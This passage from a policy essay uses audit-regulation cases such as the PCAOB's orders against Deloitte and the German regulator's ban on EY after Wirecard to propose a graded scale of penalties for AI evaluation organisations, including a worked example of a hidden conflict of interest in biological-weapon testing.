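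Boone, Khurana and Raman's *Did the 2007 PCAOB Disciplinary Order against Deloitte Impose Actual Costs* (2015) compared Deloitte with the other three large firms over the three years after the order. Deloitte became less able to keep clients and attract new ones, and its fees grew more slowly. The fine was too small to matter much to Deloitte, but it came with a real loss of business. The study found little or no evidence that Deloitte's audits improved. However, Deloitte had already changed its quality controls before the order, so some improvement may have come too early for this comparison to detect.

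The same researchers' *Audit Market Response to PCAOB Censures of US Big 4 Firms* (2018) found that investors and clients no longer reacted badly to later censures, against EY in 2012 and Deloitte in 2013. The researchers think investors and clients had learned that a censure reflected isolated failures rather than poor auditing across a firm. They may also have learned that nothing worse would follow. The largest of these fines was $2 million, and the firms had annual revenues of about $20 billion. If an AI authority issued one reprimand after another, developers might start to ignore them.

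Clients may also punish an evaluator for strictness rather than misconduct. *Don't make me look bad* (2019) found that audit offices that more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls gained less new business. If developers behave similarly, a strict AI evaluator could lose more work after a minor reprimand than a lenient one, because its clients would welcome an excuse to leave. The authority should therefore say exactly what the evaluator did wrong and which of its findings still stand.

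### EY's ban on new clients in Germany

The German audit regulator, APAS, chose a penalty for EY that didn't force any existing client to find a new auditor. EY had approved the accounts of Wirecard, a payments company, for nearly a decade. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after disclosing that half its revenue didn't exist. In 2023 APAS fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audit clients "of public interest", such as listed companies. EY could still renew its existing contracts, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*.

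EY appealed, then dropped the appeal in March 2024. The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024) reported that the ban would expire in 2026, so the appeal apparently delayed it. An evaluator that could delay a penalty for a year could test several more generations of models before the penalty took effect.

The ban's effect is hard to separate from the damage done by the scandal. EY had lost several large audit clients before the decision, as The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) noted. The University of Hamburg's *Market structure of the German auditing market* describes how KPMG overtook EY for the first time in eleven years, but mainly because EY's fees fell for non-audit work, which the ban didn't cover. EY won the biotechnology group Qiagen as an audit client during the ban, according to the Financial Times'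 *EY wins first Dax audit client since Wirecard scandal* (2024).

EY clearly survived. The market research firm Lünendonk (2026) puts EY's German revenue in 2025 at €2,656.6 million, so the fine equaled less than two hours of revenue.

APAS also sanctioned five individual auditors, but not seven others. According to the regulator's statement, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *EY, the Firm that Mishandled the Wirecard Audit, Banned in Germany* (2023), those seven had given up their appointments as auditors, and APAS could punish only current members of the profession. AI evaluators have no licensed profession to resign from, so an authority would need explicit power to sanction people who had left the field.

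### A scale for AI evaluators

An AI authority could combine these penalties with milder ones. The scale below is a proposal, and no authority uses it yet.

| Step | Effect on testing capacity | Faults it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Published correction | Almost none | An honest error |
| Another evaluator repeats the test at the first one's expense | Uses the second evaluator's time | Careless work, or an error of unknown extent |
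| Bars on individuals | Small, unless they are the only experts | A conflict of interest that someone hid from their employer |
| Outside monitor | Small, but occupies an expert | Repeated carelessness or weak internal controls |
| Ban on new engagements | None at first, then grows as contracts end | A conflict that managers knew about and concealed |
| Suspension in one specialty | Stops one kind of testing | Unsafe or unsound methods in that specialty |
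| Removal with a handover period | Total after the handover | Results falsified with managers' knowledge, or defiance of milder penalties |

An evaluator that corrects a finding should face only a light penalty, or it will hide its mistakes. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A correction could likewise mark a finding as invalid wherever a developer or regulator relies on it.

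Making an evaluator pay for a second evaluator to repeat its test is better than an ordinary fine because the money funds testing, although the repeat takes up the second evaluator's time.

Barring individuals preserves most of an organization's capacity, but somebody has to enforce the bars. The 2013 order against Deloitte was for letting a suspended former partner do work that his suspension prohibited (PCAOB, 2013). A public register of barred people would help other evaluators avoid hiring them. It should also cover hiring by developers' own testing teams, since many barred evaluators would look for work there.

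A monitor like the one KPMG accepted has to understand the evaluators' work, so will probably come from the same small pool of experts. Visiting one day a week takes a fifth of that expert's working time.

A ban on new engagements would be much harsher for an AI evaluator than it was for EY. Audits recur every year, and EY could still renew its existing contracts. Apollo's current project at OpenAI lasts four months and Transluce's lasts six weeks, so either organization could run out of work within half a year. The authority would have to decide whether a follow-up project counts as a renewal.

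If the ban left an evaluator with some clients, its work for them might improve. The University of Michigan's *Companies flee audit firms who lose big clients* describes research showing that audit offices that lose business tend to do better work over the next two years, because their staff have more time for the remaining clients. According to the same research, offices can't serve a new client immediately, because qualified auditors are hard to hire quickly. Evaluators that picked up the banned evaluator's potential clients might therefore do worse work for a while.

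Suspending an evaluator in only one specialty lets the rest of its staff keep working. In the earlier example, similarly, it was feasible to suspend half of evaluator A's work but not to remove A entirely. A partial suspension would suit a case like Irregular's, where the test machines were unsafe for hacking exercises but might have been adequate for other tests. But it does the most harm in specialties where only one or two evaluators can do the work.

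The end of Misuzu is a better model for removing an evaluator than the end of Andersen. Misuzu finished its clients' annual audits before closing, and its staff moved to other firms along with many of its clients. Depending on the new firm, between 27% and 54% of the former ChuoAoyama clients still had one of their old audit partners in 2007. An AI authority could allow a similar transfer, except for the people responsible for the misconduct. The successor should also check any tests from the handover period, because an evaluator that has lost its accreditation has little reason to be careful.

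### Where to start on the scale

An authority shouldn't always begin with the mildest step. Braithwaite (2022) proposes finding the minimum sufficient punishment incrementally, which seems right for honest errors but works less well for deliberate faults that are hard to detect. If each falsified test has a 10% chance of discovery, an evaluator that falsifies every test will on average falsify nine undetected before the authority catches one. If the authority moved up one step each time it caught the evaluator, it would reach the fifth step only after about 50 falsified tests. The authority should therefore investigate an evaluator's earlier work before treating a deliberate fault as a first offense.

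Penalties should also depend on how the evaluator responds to a violation. An evaluator that reports its own conflict of interest within a week might get a correction and a bar on one person, while one that deletes the relevant emails deserves a much harsher penalty for the same conflict. Otherwise an evaluator that discovers a fault has little reason to admit it.

Better detection would do more than any refinement of the penalty steps. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) asks what theories such as the enforcement pyramid offer regulators that struggle to detect violations and can't easily redeploy staff. A new AI authority would probably have both problems.

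### Why fines fit poorly

The PCAOB's $1 million fine made no real difference to Deloitte's finances, but the same fine would equal two months of operating costs for the small evaluator that spends $500,000 a month. The evaluator would have to cut staff, which would reduce testing capacity just as a suspension would. Raising a fine also adds no deterrence once the fine exceeds what an evaluator owns. An evaluator with $800,000 would lose the same amount whether it was fined $1 million or $50 million.

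A nonprofit may pass the cost of a fine on to its donors, who had no part in the misconduct. Some donors might then give less, which would at least put pressure on the nonprofit's managers, but they might also stop funding tests that the public needs.

Lawsuits raise the same problem with larger sums. Cunningham notes that a $73 million judgment helped bankrupt the audit firm Laventhol & Horwath. German law caps an auditor's liability in a case like Wirecard at €4 million unless the auditor acted intentionally, and people at EY were relieved when APAS didn't find intent. A cap that high would protect EY but not an evaluator with 20 employees.

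The risk of a lawsuit could also drive evaluators away from the most dangerous models, as Brundage and colleagues fear. Suppose the small evaluator charges $500,000 to test such a model, and the work costs it $495,000. If there is a 1% chance that a lawsuit will take its entire $800,000, the expected loss is $8,000, more than the $5,000 it would make. The evaluator could raise its price, but a competitor with no savings to lose could undercut it.

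*Audit Market Response to PCAOB Censures of US Big 4 Firms* cites research suggesting that the threat of PCAOB inspections led nearly half of small American auditors to stop auditing public companies. The average quality of small auditors' work apparently rose as a result. If careless AI evaluators left in the same way, the improvement might be worth the loss of capacity, but there are so few evaluators that also losing even a handful of good ones would be serious.

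Insurance is one response, because it turns a rare and ruinous loss into a yearly premium, and an insurer can charge careless evaluators more. But insurers need many customers who are unlikely to have losses at the same time. If ten evaluators each had a 2% yearly chance of a $20 million claim, the average premium would have to be at least $400,000 a year, and a single claim would use up five years of everyone's premiums. Several evaluators that used the same defective test might all face claims at once. Insurers also have little experience with AI evaluation, and some have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject those requests quickly.

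Cunningham expected his plan for compulsory insurance of financial statements to help new audit firms compete. An AI developer could insure itself against harm from its model, and the insurer could choose and pay the evaluator. An evaluator that did poor work would then lose the insurer's business rather than its own savings. But the insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit, so it would have less reason to pay for tests of dangers that could cost far more.

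The other reply is a safe harbor from lawsuits for evaluators that act in good faith. Because the protection is conditional, an authority could also withdraw it as a penalty without stopping the evaluator's work. But an evaluator without protection might refuse to test the most dangerous models, so this penalty suits evaluators that mostly do routine testing.

### A hidden conflict in biological testing

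The scale of penalties is hardest to apply when nobody else can do the evaluator's work. Imagine that only one evaluator can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Its lead biologist owns shares in a developer whose models the evaluator has cleared, and its managers knew about the shares but told nobody.

The conflict of interest concerns one developer, so the authority can let the evaluator keep testing other developers' models. It can also bar the managers who hid the shares, since other people can replace them. Barring the biologist might end biological testing, so the authority could make the biologist sell the shares and continue under supervision, running tests but no longer interpreting the results.

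The authority also has to decide what to do with the earlier results. No other evaluator can repeat the tests, but checking a test is usually easier than designing one, so a government or university biologist could check the records and watch other members of the evaluator's staff rerun them. Until then, the authority could still trust any alarming findings about this developer's models, because they went against the financial interest of the biologist who held the shares. It should treat the reassuring findings as unverified and delay the developer's next major release until the evaluator has repeated the tests. The delay would be hard on the developer if it hadn't known about the shares.

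These penalties may be too mild for managers who concealed a conflict in such dangerous work, and the evaluator itself would lose very little. The authority could also announce that the evaluator's biological accreditation will end in a year, and use public money to train a successor. But the evaluator will take this threat seriously only if it expects the successor to be ready. If it sees a 30% chance that another organization will be ready in time, the threat of losing an accreditation worth $10 million is an expected loss of only $3 million. The evaluator would also have a reason to train its replacement badly, which the authority could offset by shortening the managers' bans if the successor passes a trial test.

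If the evaluator had invented its results, the authority should remove it at once, even if no successor is available. The models it claimed to have tested were already untested, so the public would lose no real protection. Developers and governments would also stop relying on the invented results.
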